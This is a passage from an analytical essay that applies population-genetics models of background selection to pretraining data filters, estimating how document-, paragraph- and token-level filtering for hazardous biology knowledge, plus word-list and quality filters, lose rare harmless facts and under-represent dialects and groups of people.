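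Recombination moves an allele from one chromosome to another without changing the number of copies. Restating a fact in another document adds a copy, so it gives more protection, provided the fact survives the rewriting. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) had a language model rephrase web pages and noticed that longer inputs produced simpler, less detailed text. They split the pages into short segments to reduce the problem, but did not check the results for factual accuracy. Gilestro compares recombination to merging models, which suits a theory of what models inherit, but restatement is the better match for following a fact from one document to another.

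### One filter

Suppose *n* documents state a fact and a filter removes each one independently with probability *q*. The corpus loses the fact only if the filter removes all *n* documents, which happens with probability *qⁿ*.

If *q* is 0.3, a fact with one carrier has a 30% chance of disappearing. The chance falls to 9% with two carriers, 2.7% with three, and about one in 29 billion with twenty. A *q* of 0.3 is high for a filter aimed at dangerous content, but low for some quality filters. According to Su and colleagues, the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another web corpus, remove around 90% of the data. At that rate, and still assuming independence, a fact with twenty carriers has a 12% chance of disappearing.

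### Several filters in a row

Now suppose that the documents pass through *K* different filters, each of which removes a share *q* of the documents that reach it, and that no new copies of the fact appear along the way. If the filters make independent errors, a document gets through all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*K*. The chance that at least one filter removes it is 1 minus that figure. The fact disappears if this happens to all *n* carriers, which has probability

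(1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*)^*n*.

With a *q* of 0.3 and five filters, each document has a 17% chance of passing all five. A fact with three carriers has a 58% chance of disappearing, and a fact with twenty has a 2.5% chance. The loss grows quickly because a fact that survives one filter often reaches the next with fewer carriers. If a fact that started with three carriers returned to three after each filter it survived, its chance of disappearing over all five would be only 13%.

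### Facts close to the hazard

In practice, *q* varies from fact to fact because filters target particular subjects. Suppose a quarter of facts are close enough to the hazard that a filter removes each of their carriers with probability 0.9, while the probability for all other facts is 0.1. The average *q* is still 0.3, but the losses are very different.

| Chance of disappearing | One filter, 3 carriers | One filter, 20 carriers | Five filters, 3 carriers | Five filters, 20 carriers |
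|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every fact has a *q* of 0.3 | 2.7% | almost 0 | 58% | 2.5% |
| Facts close to the hazard (*q* = 0.9) | 73% | 12% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| All other facts (*q* = 0.1) | 0.1% | almost 0 | 7% | almost 0 |
| Average for the mixed corpus | 18% | 3% | 30% | 25% |

A single filter removes nearly seven times as many three-carrier facts from the mixed corpus as from the uniform one. After five filters, the mixed corpus has lost fewer of these facts than the uniform one, because most of them were always unlikely to be removed. But it has lost almost everything close to the hazard, including facts with twenty carriers. A filter's overall removal rate therefore poorly predicts how it affects any one subject.

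Where a new copy appears also matters. A fact with three carriers close to the hazard has a 73% chance of disappearing after one filter. A fourth carrier of the same kind lowers the chance to 66%. If the fourth carrier is instead a document on a safer subject, with a *q* of 0.1, the chance drops to 7%.

Carriers can also be kept or removed together because they are copies of the same text. Su and colleagues report that near-duplicates make up around 80% of the text in both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. A filter will nearly always treat twenty reprints of an article alike, so a fact found only in those reprints has about a 30% chance of disappearing, the same as if it had one carrier.

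Most cases fall between full independence and identical copies. Gilestro gives a formula for the chance that at least one of several models still holds an item when their holdings are correlated. Adapted to documents, it gives the chance that a filter removes every carrier as

*ρq* + (1 − *ρ*)*qⁿ*,

where *ρ* is the probability that all the carriers share one fate. With a *ρ* of 0.2 and a *q* of 0.3, the chance is 8% for three carriers and 6% for twenty. Adding carriers of the same kind can never bring it below *ρq*, which is 6% here.

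### Filters that make the same mistakes

Five correlated filters, which tend to reject the same documents, remove fewer in total than five independent filters would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of correlation in nine language models from seven families. Each model judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine models were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The effective number of independent judges among *K* is

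*K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is now the correlation between errors. This gives about two independent judges for a panel of five and 2.2 for a panel of nine. However many judges of this kind join the panel, the number cannot exceed 2.6. Choosing better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

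The shared-fate formula also applies to one document put through several filters. The chance that at least one filter removes it is *ρq* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*). With five filters, this chance is 83% if the filters are independent and 62% with Kohli's correlation. The chance of losing a fact found in three documents falls from 58% to 24%. Kohli's models were judging sentences, not choosing training data, so these figures only illustrate how much the assumption of independence matters.

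Filters designed for different purposes can disagree much more. Su and colleagues took 11.4 million documents that at least one of two quality classifiers had rated highly. One classifier scored educational value, and the other was trained on instructions and popular explanations. Only 10.1% of the documents were rated highly by both, and running the second classifier on the documents the first had accepted would remove 78% of them. The classifiers were still not independent. In a related test they accepted about 8% and 11% of the text, and independent choices at those rates would have overlapped on around 5% of the documents that either accepted. Still, a sequence of filters with different aims is closer to independent, and so more destructive, than a sequence of filters for the same hazard.

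### Running the same filter twice

An unchanged filter gives the same result for a document on every pass, so the formula for *K* filters does not apply to running one filter *K* times. If *q* is 0.3, a fact with three carriers has a 2.7% chance of disappearing whether the filter runs once or five times. Treating the five passes as independent filters would wrongly give 58%.

Stored documents do not mutate, so loss compounds only if the filter or the text changes.

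Some filters change their decisions even when nobody edits their rules. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common kind of quality filter that keeps a chosen fraction of the documents it receives. If that fraction is 10%, a second run keeps only 1% of the original corpus, even though no document's score has changed. The cut-off rises because the remaining documents have higher scores on average. Retraining a classifier on the filtered corpus also creates a new filter. A language model whose grades are partly random is, in effect, a new filter on each run, because it may reject a document that it accepted before.

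A document's text can change while the filter stays the same. An article on a basketball conference might pass a biology filter for years, until an editor adds a paragraph about the season that the pandemic cut short. A model that rewrites the article could also introduce a flagged term. Either change puts a previously safe document at risk in the next round, much as a new harmful mutation puts a chromosome at risk.

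### Flagged passages over many rounds

The genetic formulas become relevant when documents keep gaining flagged passages. Let *U* be the average number of newly flagged passages a document gains each round. Let *s* be the chance that any one of these passages causes the document's removal in a given round. *s* would be below 1 if, for example, the developer used a different filter each round and only some of the filters caught the passage. Let *r* be the chance each round that someone restates a given fact in a document without the flagged passage. Assume that copies of the surviving documents replace the removed ones, so the corpus stays the same size.

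Suppose *U* is 0.05, or one new flagged passage per twenty documents per round. Without restatement, the retention ratio *B* at equilibrium is exp(−*U*/*s*). If *s* is 0.1, the corpus keeps 61% of the harmless variation it would have without filtering. If *s* is 1, the filter removes every flagged document immediately, and the corpus keeps 95%.

The more thorough filter does less damage, which seems backwards. Both filters remove the same number of documents, because at equilibrium removals must match the arrival of new passages. Each filter therefore removes about 5% of documents per round, whatever the value of *s*.

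The two cases differ in which documents remain to be copied. When *s* is 0.1, a flagged passage lasts ten rounds on average, and 39% of documents contain at least one at any time. Some of these documents are copied to replace removed ones. A fact that appears only in flagged documents may therefore spread to more documents for a while, but those documents also contain the flagged passage, and filters will eventually remove them all. When *s* is 1, the filter removes flagged documents before they can be copied, so every replacement is a copy of a clean document.

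Restatement changes the comparison because facts have more time to be restated when filters remove documents slowly. If *r* is 0.2, the proportion kept at an *s* of 0.1 rises from 61% to about 95%, according to the formula exp(−*Us*/(*s* + *r*)²). The chance that someone restates a fact before a filter removes its document is roughly *r*/(*r* + *s*), or two in three.

| Chance of removal per round (*s*) | Kept with no restatement | Kept with *r* = 0.2, simple formula | Kept with *r* = 0.2, fuller formula |
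|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 37% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 95% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 94% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| 1 | 95% | 97% | 95% |

*The effect of recombination on background selection* (Nordborg, Charlesworth and Charlesworth, 1996) gives the fuller formula. It replaces *r* with *r*(1 − *s*), because a fact can leave a flagged document only if the document survives the filter. In each round, the link between the fact and the passage remains with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*), so it lasts 1/(*s* + *r* − *sr*) rounds on average. The simple formula omits the *sr* term, which makes little difference for a fruit fly mutation with an *s* of 0.02 but matters when *s* and *r* are both large. When *s* is 1, restatement should not help, but under the simple formula it raises the proportion kept from 95% to 97%.

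Nordborg and colleagues also showed that, for a single harmful site, the loss is greatest when *s* and *r* are about equal. The table shows the same pattern, with the lowest values in the restatement columns at or near an *s* of 0.2. Slow removal is therefore worse than prompt removal only when restatement is rare. If people restate facts much faster than filters remove documents, most of the facts survive.

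The formulas also assume that each harmful mutation reduces fitness by the same proportion, however many others are present. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* did not fit this assumption because of its two-term rule. Nordborg and colleagues simulated a milder departure from it, in which each extra mutation did more damage than the one before, and their formula still worked with an average value of *s*. They did not test anything as abrupt as a two-term rule.

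### Objections to the analogy

The equilibrium results depend heavily on reproduction, and documents don't reproduce. If a corpus starts clean, nobody copies or replaces its documents, and *U* is still 0.05, a filter with an *s* of 1 removes 22% of the facts that had one carrier in five rounds, but a filter with an *s* of 0.1 removes only 6%. Slow removal now looks better, although part of the difference is delay, because the slower filter hasn't yet removed many of the flagged documents. Applying the equilibrium result to an archive of fixed documents would therefore give the wrong answer about which filter loses more facts in the short run.

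Still, some text does multiply. The near-duplicates in web corpora are evidence of extensive copying, and models can generate new documents from old ones. Both Gilestro and *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* treat this generation as inheritance. Some evidence also suggests that genetic models of selection can describe such a process. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures. They treated the setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt as selection that cuts off the extremes of a trait. Their genetic model matched how fine detail in the pictures changed from round to round. Because it does not cover linked loss, it supports using selection models in general more than using background selection.

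A large corpus does not by itself protect rare facts from chance loss. Drift is very slow in a population as large as the 410 million documents in *Deep Ignorance*, but the probability of losing a particular fact, *qⁿ*, does not depend on the size of the corpus. A fact with three carriers is equally vulnerable in a corpus of a thousand documents and in one of a billion, if *q* is the same. A bigger corpus helps only if it contains more carriers of that fact, and it will probably also contain many additional facts with very few carriers.

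The genetic results support this. In Matheson and Masel's simulations, population size made little difference to the proportion of diversity lost. In Li and Berg's formula for how the loss depends on a variant's frequency, population size appears only multiplied by the frequency, and that product is half the number of copies. The formula therefore gives the same loss for a given number of copies whether the population is ten thousand or ten million.

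The number of rounds is a more serious problem. With an *s* of 0.1, the average number of flagged passages per document takes 22 rounds to get 90% of the way to equilibrium. Diversity takes far longer, because it depends on drift across the whole population. Comeron notes that fruit flies can need hundreds of thousands of years to recover from a severe fall in numbers, depending mainly on their effective population size. By the same reasoning, a corpus of 410 million documents would need something like hundreds of millions of rounds, which is more than any developer will run.

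Geneticists face a version of this problem, since real populations grow, shrink and divide. *A model for background selection in non-equilibrium populations* addresses such cases. For documents, it is simpler to directly calculate the loss after a given number of rounds, as in the five-round example above. This also suits the practical question better, because a model trained after the third round learns from every document still present, including those the fourth round will remove, while a long-run genetic formula excludes individuals whose descendants will die out.

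The last objection is that filters judge whole documents, so the last paragraph is as likely to be lost as the first. On a chromosome, linked loss decreases with distance from the harmful site. Nordborg and colleagues also found that the exponent in the formula is about half as large near the tip of a long chromosome, where harmful mutations can arise on only one side, as it is in the middle.

This makes a document like a chromosome without recombination, which is the simplest case in the theory. The theory also predicts that filtering smaller units should lose less, and an experiment by Rathi and Radford tests this. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed either whole documents or individual tokens from the training data of models with 521 million parameters. When the two methods weakened the models' grasp of medical text equally, the models trained with token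 filtering predicted the text of biology papers better. The experiment used separate classifiers for documents and tokens, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from the smaller units alone.

### What carries over

The early loss of rare items that start out attached to something unwanted is the part of background selection that applies best to documents. A new variant on a chromosome with a harmful mutation usually disappears before it can spread, and a fact found in only one document disappears when a filter removes that document for containing a flagged passage. Neither case requires equilibrium, a constant population size or many generations. In genetics this loss takes about 1/*s* generations, as Li and Berg explain, while a filter that removes every flagged document completes it in a single round.

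In genetics, however, the cull leaves a deficit mainly among common variants, because mutation keeps supplying new rare ones. Nothing automatically replenishes old, obscure facts in a corpus, so the deficit there appears among the rarest facts, and a test based on common facts would miss most of it.

The origin of the copies also matters. Ten copies of a young genetic variant usually descend from one mutation and share the chromosome on which it arose. If ten documents that state a fact are reprints of one article, they resemble the genetic case, and a filter is likely to treat them alike. If they were written by people who learned the fact separately, they are more likely to differ in what else they mention, and *qⁿ* is the better estimate.

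Long-run effective population size is the part of the genetic model that applies least well to documents. It requires survivors to refill the population every generation for long enough that everyone descends from the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations. A filtered corpus may shrink instead, and the developer may replace the lost text with new pages that don't derive from the old ones. In that case, no single smaller population size describes the filtered corpus, and the facts lost depend on which documents the filter removed and what else they contained.

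## Useful text removed because it shares a document with harmful text

The amount of harmless text a filter removes with each flagged passage depends on the filter's unit of removal, the smallest piece of text it can remove separately. Most filters remove whole documents, but some remove lines, sentences or single tokens, and a few block entire websites.

Suppose a 2,000-token document contains 60 flagged tokens, in three passages of 20 tokens each. Each passage falls within a single 30-token sentence, and each is in a different 200-token paragraph.

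| Unit of removal | Tokens removed | Harmless tokens lost | Share of the harmless text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Document | 2,000 | 1,940 | 100% |
| Paragraph | 600 | 540 | 28% |
| Sentence | 90 | 30 | 1.5% |
| Token | 60 | 0 | 0% |

If all three passages were in one paragraph, removing it would delete 140 harmless tokens instead of 540. Removing the whole document deletes 1,940 wherever the passages are. If the document states a fact once, in a sentence with no flagged tokens, document removal always deletes that copy, paragraph removal deletes it about 27% of the time, and the two finer cuts never delete it.

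The last row assumes a perfect classifier. Rathi and Radford's token classifier had an error rate of about 11%. If it made mistakes at that rate on harmless text, it would remove around 210 of the 1,940 harmless tokens, whereas document removal loses all of them.

### Mixed units in real pipelines

Developers often combine filters that work on different units of text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes or redacts unwanted content and scrubs personal details from the training text. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a German-first model for phones, uses a block list of web addresses, a line filter and a document filter. Its profanity rule is based on the proportion of profane words, so one swear word does not remove a document. A rule like this keeps the offending text along with the harmless text, which may be acceptable for swearing but not for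 weapons instructions.

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove bad lines wherever they could and keep the rest of the page. They were filtering for quality rather than harm, but removing whole documents discards good text in either case. They started with a sample of the web that had 42.4 billion tokens left after they filtered it by address and language and removed duplicates. Standard document-level filters, including a list of banned words, cut this to 23.4 billion. When they dropped the banned-word list and dealt with the same problems line by line, they kept 27.2 billion, and a small model trained on the result scored slightly higher on general tests (45.5 against 44.2). They also changed several other rules, so filtering by line may not account for the whole gain.

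Adding line-level cleaning while keeping the document-level rules left only 21.0 billion tokens, so finer filtering saves text only if it replaces coarser filtering.

Even the final version of FLUX discards a whole document if line cleaning removes more than 5% of its tokens. If each sentence in the example above were a line, removing the three flagged sentences would cut 4.5% of the document, and FLUX would keep the rest. If a fourth were flagged, the cut would rise to 6%, and FLUX would discard the whole document.

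### What the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed public account of a filter for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, included many more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions.

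The stronger version of the filter removed every annealing document that the keyword list caught, which was 9.36% of all annealing documents. The weaker version also used a classifier, which kept about 3.9 million of the 8.3 million documents caught (about 47%) and lowered the share removed to 4.96%. In the first stage, both versions used only the keyword list, which removed 8.42% of documents.

The number of documents a second filtering stage saves depends heavily on its threshold. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained on data filtered with the classifier in both training stages, with the threshold raised from 0.0105 to 0.5. This filter removed only 0.94% of first-stage documents and 2.02% of annealing documents, so the classifier accepted 89% and 78% of what the keywords had caught. They did not include this model in their main tests, so it is unclear how much dangerous knowledge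 the higher threshold let through. Computation is not much of an obstacle to a second filtering stage, since building the whole pipeline and running it on both training stages took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

A second stage mainly saves documents that mention a hazard without explaining it. It doesn't save the harmless parts of a document that contains dangerous material, because the classifier's decision still applies to the whole document. The developers could have removed only the chunks above the threshold, since the classifier already scored long documents in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. For a document of 40,000 tokens with one high-scoring chunk, this would have kept about four fifths of the text.

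O'Brien and colleagues print twelve randomly chosen annealing documents that the weaker filter removed, two from each of six sources. Some are close to what the filter targets, such as an abstract about hepatitis B. The filter removed others by mistake, including a question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

Filtering can remove harmless facts because they appear alongside a flagged subject. For example, a news story on oil prices in late 2021 reports that a group of oil producers planned to pump another 400,000 barrels a day from January. It also mentions the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, because fear of new lockdowns was moving the market. Most other oil price reports from that day probably mentioned Omicron for the same reason. A filter that flags the coronavirus would tend to remove these reports together, so having many of them would protect the price history less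 than their number suggests.

Another of the twelve is a summary of a study on lung transplants in mice, which found that animals lacking a certain receptor survived an otherwise lethal immune attack. The original paper would report the same finding in much the same vocabulary, so the filter might well remove both.

A third document is a set of English-to-French translation exercises. It contains a line about vector graphics, a sentence on drought monitoring, and a reference to a United Nations report. The three are unrelated and were lost together only because they were in the same file.

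Most of the removed annealing documents were scientific papers or web pages. The two versions of the filter agreed on these much more often than on questions and answers from the StackExchange websites, where O'Brien and colleagues thought most removals were probably mistakes. They did not measure the filters' accuracy on the training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They also did not count how much harmless text was in the documents the filters correctly removed, so they give examples of useful text lost this way but do not estimate how much was lost.

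### What the test scores can detect

*Deep Ignorance* reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" in its abstract. The table gives the main scores behind this claim. The hazard column shows accuracy on 868 four-option questions about risky biology, chosen because other models could not reliably guess the answers from the options alone. MMLU is a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and in LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage. The average also includes two tests of everyday common sense.

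| First-stage filter | Annealing filter | Hazard | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 43.0% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

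Guessing would give 25% on the hazard questions, so the weaker filter (third row) removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, with almost no change in MMLU. Using keywords alone in both stages lowered MMLU by 1.7 points and did not lower the hazard score any further. On a harder version of the hazard test, where the model did not see the options together, keywords alone gave a slightly lower score (24.4% against 26.8%). The second stage spared millions of documents from removal with little loss of safety.

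O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by how little the general scores changed, and took this as a sign that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That is reasonable for the abilities they tested, because the scores would probably have dropped if removing 8% of documents had damaged the models' reading, common sense or textbook knowledge.

But these benchmarks could not have detected the loss of rare facts. The passages in LAMBADA contain the clues needed to complete them, and the common-sense tests are about everyday situations. Only MMLU depends much on specific facts, and most of those are the kind that textbooks repeat.

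Even a fact-based test would need to be very sensitive to detect the loss. Suppose 1% of the questions on a four-option test depend on facts that a filter has completely removed, and the unfiltered model knew all of them. The filtered model would still guess a quarter of these correctly, so its overall score would fall by only 0.75 points. O'Brien and colleagues report a gap of about that size for the unfiltered model alone, which scored 44.9% and 45.7% on MMLU in two separate comparisons. The seven-point rise in LAMBADA under the weaker filter is also hard to attribute to the removal of biology. Variation this large would hide a 0.75-point loss.

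The models were also too weak to learn much of the rare knowledge that filtering could remove. An unfiltered model that scores 45% on exam questions probably never learned most facts that appear in only three documents, so filtering would barely change its score on them. A larger model could learn more of those facts, so it would lose more from filtering. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, partly by repeating documents, which may have helped their general scores but could not replace missing facts.

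O'Brien and colleagues tested high school and college biology separately, as harmless knowledge that a model should keep. They give the results only in a chart, and their written conclusion covers abilities outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both this test and the test of other subjects because the questions overlapped too much with the hazard test. But harmless facts in those two fields are among the most likely to share a document with something the filter targets. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard tests miss.

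### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge to keep. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not public health or non-medical genetics.

They tried two ways of filtering tokens. Masking lets the model read the flagged tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking leaves the surrounding sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about the flagged words. Removal prevents this but breaks up the text. Both methods apply to short spans more than to isolated words, because the labelling process extended each label to related neighbours.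 For example, the aim was to label the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Filtering whole documents discards useful text because many documents in the corpus mix medical and non-medical text. A filter that removed every document containing any medical tokens would remove about 77% of documents. One that removed only documents that were more than 10% medical would remove 37% and still leave medical passages in many of the rest. The document classifier that Rathi and Radford used flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

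If the flagged documents were of average length, the non-medical tokens in them would make up about 9% of the corpus. The share of useful knowledge lost would be smaller, because many of these tokens are ordinary words in sentences about medicine, not parts of separate facts.

Token filtering also removed medical knowledge more thoroughly than document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation. A model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly output contaminated food, while the model trained with masking output bullying, peer pressure and social media.

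Such small cuts can work partly because a minority of tokens may carry much of the relevant knowledge. In an experiment described in *Bergson* (2026), researchers further trained one of the *Deep Ignorance* models on a mixture consisting mostly of papers about risky biology. They then estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's performance on hazard questions and repeated the training without the 10% that contributed most. The model's error measure on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. However, they chose the tokens by their estimated effect on the same test, which a developer filtering a corpus before training would not know. The experiment also did not measure the effect on harmless knowledge.

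### The cost to biology

A fair comparison has to hold the damage to medicine constant, since any filter can spare biology by removing less. Rathi and Radford did this by varying the thresholds of both classifiers and measuring each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts a text. Token filtering had an advantage on biology papers, which they show in a chart but do not quantify.

On multiple-choice biology questions, the largest models scored about the same under either method and slightly below the unfiltered model, although token filtering had removed more medicine. Performance in other subjects did not noticeably change.

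*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated much of this set-up while testing a different safeguard, and it does give figures. Its document filter removed 20% of all tokens, and its token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filtering.

| Model parameters | Documents: medicine | Documents: biology | Tokens: medicine | Tokens: biology |
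|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token filtering did about twice as much damage to medicine as document filtering, usually while removing less text, but it also did about twice as much damage to biology. Each unit of damage to medicine came with 0.24 to 0.35 units of damage to biology under document filtering and 0.25 to 0.33 under token filtering. By these ratios alone, token filtering has almost no advantage over document filtering.

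The ratios do not contradict Rathi and Radford, because the two filters in each row removed different amounts of medicine. To remove as much medicine as the token filter, the document filter would have to remove well over 20% of the corpus. It removes the most medical documents first, so each further document would contain less medicine, and the damage to biology would probably rise faster than the damage to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi did not test this, so the evidence for an advantage at equal medical loss is Rathi and Radford's chart.

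Only part of the drop in biology performance comes from removing biology text that shares a document with medical text. Medical text also covers biology directly, in subjects such as physiology and virology, so a model trained without text on how the kidneys work will do worse in both medicine and biology, however precise the filter is.

The tests may also miss some of the useful knowledge that is lost when it shares a document with harmful text. Rathi and Radford removed medical documents and medical tokens from their biology test, so it measures biology that appears apart from medicine. Glarou and Jaggi measured general ability on documents that their document filter would have kept. On that test, document filtering scored slightly better than no filtering and token filtering slightly worse, but the test could not include harmless facts found only in documents that the filter removes.

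### Why finer cuts resemble recombination

Frequent recombination shortens the stretch of chromosome that is lost along with a harmful mutation. In data filtering, the unit of removal, such as a document or a paragraph, directly determines how much text is lost along with a harmful passage.

The mathematics is similar too. Without recombination, the retention ratio is exp(−*U*/*s*), where *U*/*s* is the average number of harmful mutations on the stretch that is inherited together. Suppose that flagged passages are scattered at random through a corpus, with an average of *d* per token, and that a filter removes units of *ℓ* tokens. A unit contains *dℓ* flagged passages on average, so the chance that it contains none, and that a harmless sentence in it survives, is

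exp(−*dℓ*).

With three flagged passages per 2,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, a harmless sentence has a 5% chance of surviving if the filter removes whole 2,000-token documents. The chance is 74% if it removes 200-token paragraphs and 96% if it removes 30-token sentences. Making the removed unit ten times shorter has the same effect as making flagged passages ten times rarer.

Flagged passages in real data cluster in documents about the hazard rather than being scattered at random. As a result, more documents are completely clean than the formula predicts, and making finer cuts preserves less of the useful text than it predicts.

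Recombination and restatement both move harmless content into new documents, away from the harmful text. Removing only the harmful passages instead leaves a useful fact in its original document. This works in a single round of filtering and does not require anyone to write a new document. But it adds no copies, so a fact that appeared in only one document still does, and a later filter that works on whole documents could remove it.

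Removing smaller pieces of text helps most when a useful fact and hazardous material are in the same document by accident. If a token filter had hidden only the mention of COVID-19 in the basketball article, the article would have kept the seeding rule but lost the reason the tournament was cancelled. In the hepatitis B abstract, nearly every sentence is about the disease, the patients or their blood cells. Filtering that subject token by token would leave little except connecting words, so it would preserve almost no more knowledge than removing the whole document.

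## Useful text that filters mistake for harmful or low-quality text

A filter can also remove a document that contains nothing harmful. A keyword may be used in an innocent sense, or a classifier may respond to a dialect, subject or writing style. Unlike in linked loss, the harmless content itself triggers the filter.

In genetics, this mistake corresponds to direct selection against a harmless variant, as if it reduced fitness by a fraction *s*. Recombination can separate a variant from a harmful neighbour, but here selection acts on the variant itself, so its expected frequency falls each generation however often chromosomes exchange segments.

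Removing only the sentence that triggers a filter, rather than the whole document, still removes whatever that sentence states. Restating the fact elsewhere helps only if the new wording doesn't trigger the filter too. A writer can avoid slang or bad punctuation, but can't easily avoid naming a disease when stating a fact about it.

Both kinds of loss can affect one document. In the basketball article, the filter probably mistook the mention of COVID-19 for harmful or low-quality text, and the seeding rule was lost along with it.

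### A list of forbidden words

An early example is C4, a corpus made from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its developers removed every document that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but those documents contained 21% of the tokens. They averaged 1,400 tokens, while the remaining documents averaged about 430. Long documents are at greater risk of removal, as they are with filters that process documents in chunks.

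Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The other 69% of the documents were not necessarily harmless, because a cluster's general subject is weak evidence about any one document in it.

They also read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Only 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The list had therefore mostly removed the kind of content it targeted, but also documents about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

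The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets, to assign each document to its most likely variety of English. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Some of the gap may come from slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use without offence. The model may misclassify web pages, which differ a lot from tweets, and few documents fell into the first two groups. African American English made up 0.07% of the final corpus.

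At these rates, one pass of the list cuts the ratio of African American English to White-aligned English to 62% of its original value. If each removal is independent, a fact found in only three documents has a 7% chance of disappearing if they are in African American English, compared with 0.02% if they are in White-aligned English. Five different filters with the same bias and independent errors would cut the ratio to about 9% of its original value. Rewriting the documents in standard English might save the facts, but the corpus would still lose examples of the dialect.

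### Seven filters and the people they remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models. They grouped the methods for keeping harmful text out of training data into eight types, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and blocked web addresses. Most recent reports gave too little detail to reproduce the filtering, and the reports they examined for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not describe any filtering of harmful text.

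They then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. Software found around 128,000 mentions of people per sample and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

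| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
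| Quality classifier (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The five harm filters removed mentions of women one to four times as often as mentions of men of the same origin. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters worsen women's underrepresentation, but the change is small. Women's share of mentions fell from 21.5% before filtering to 21.2% after C4's word list. The last quality classifier in the table removed far more text, and it removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women, so women's share rose to 24.7%. In a pipeline with both filters, the quality classifier would affect the balance much more.

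The filters also removed some text as intended. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor.

The study covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it provides little evidence about obscure people. Its harm filters also removed single sentences, whereas C4's developers removed whole documents, so the same list would have removed more mentions under C4's rule.

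The five most common matches for the Hatebase list, which targets racist and misogynist language, included "married to" and "of white". A sentence saying whom a scientist was married to would therefore trigger the filter. The fact would be lost even if the filter removed only that sentence or only the matching words, since those words state how the two people are related.

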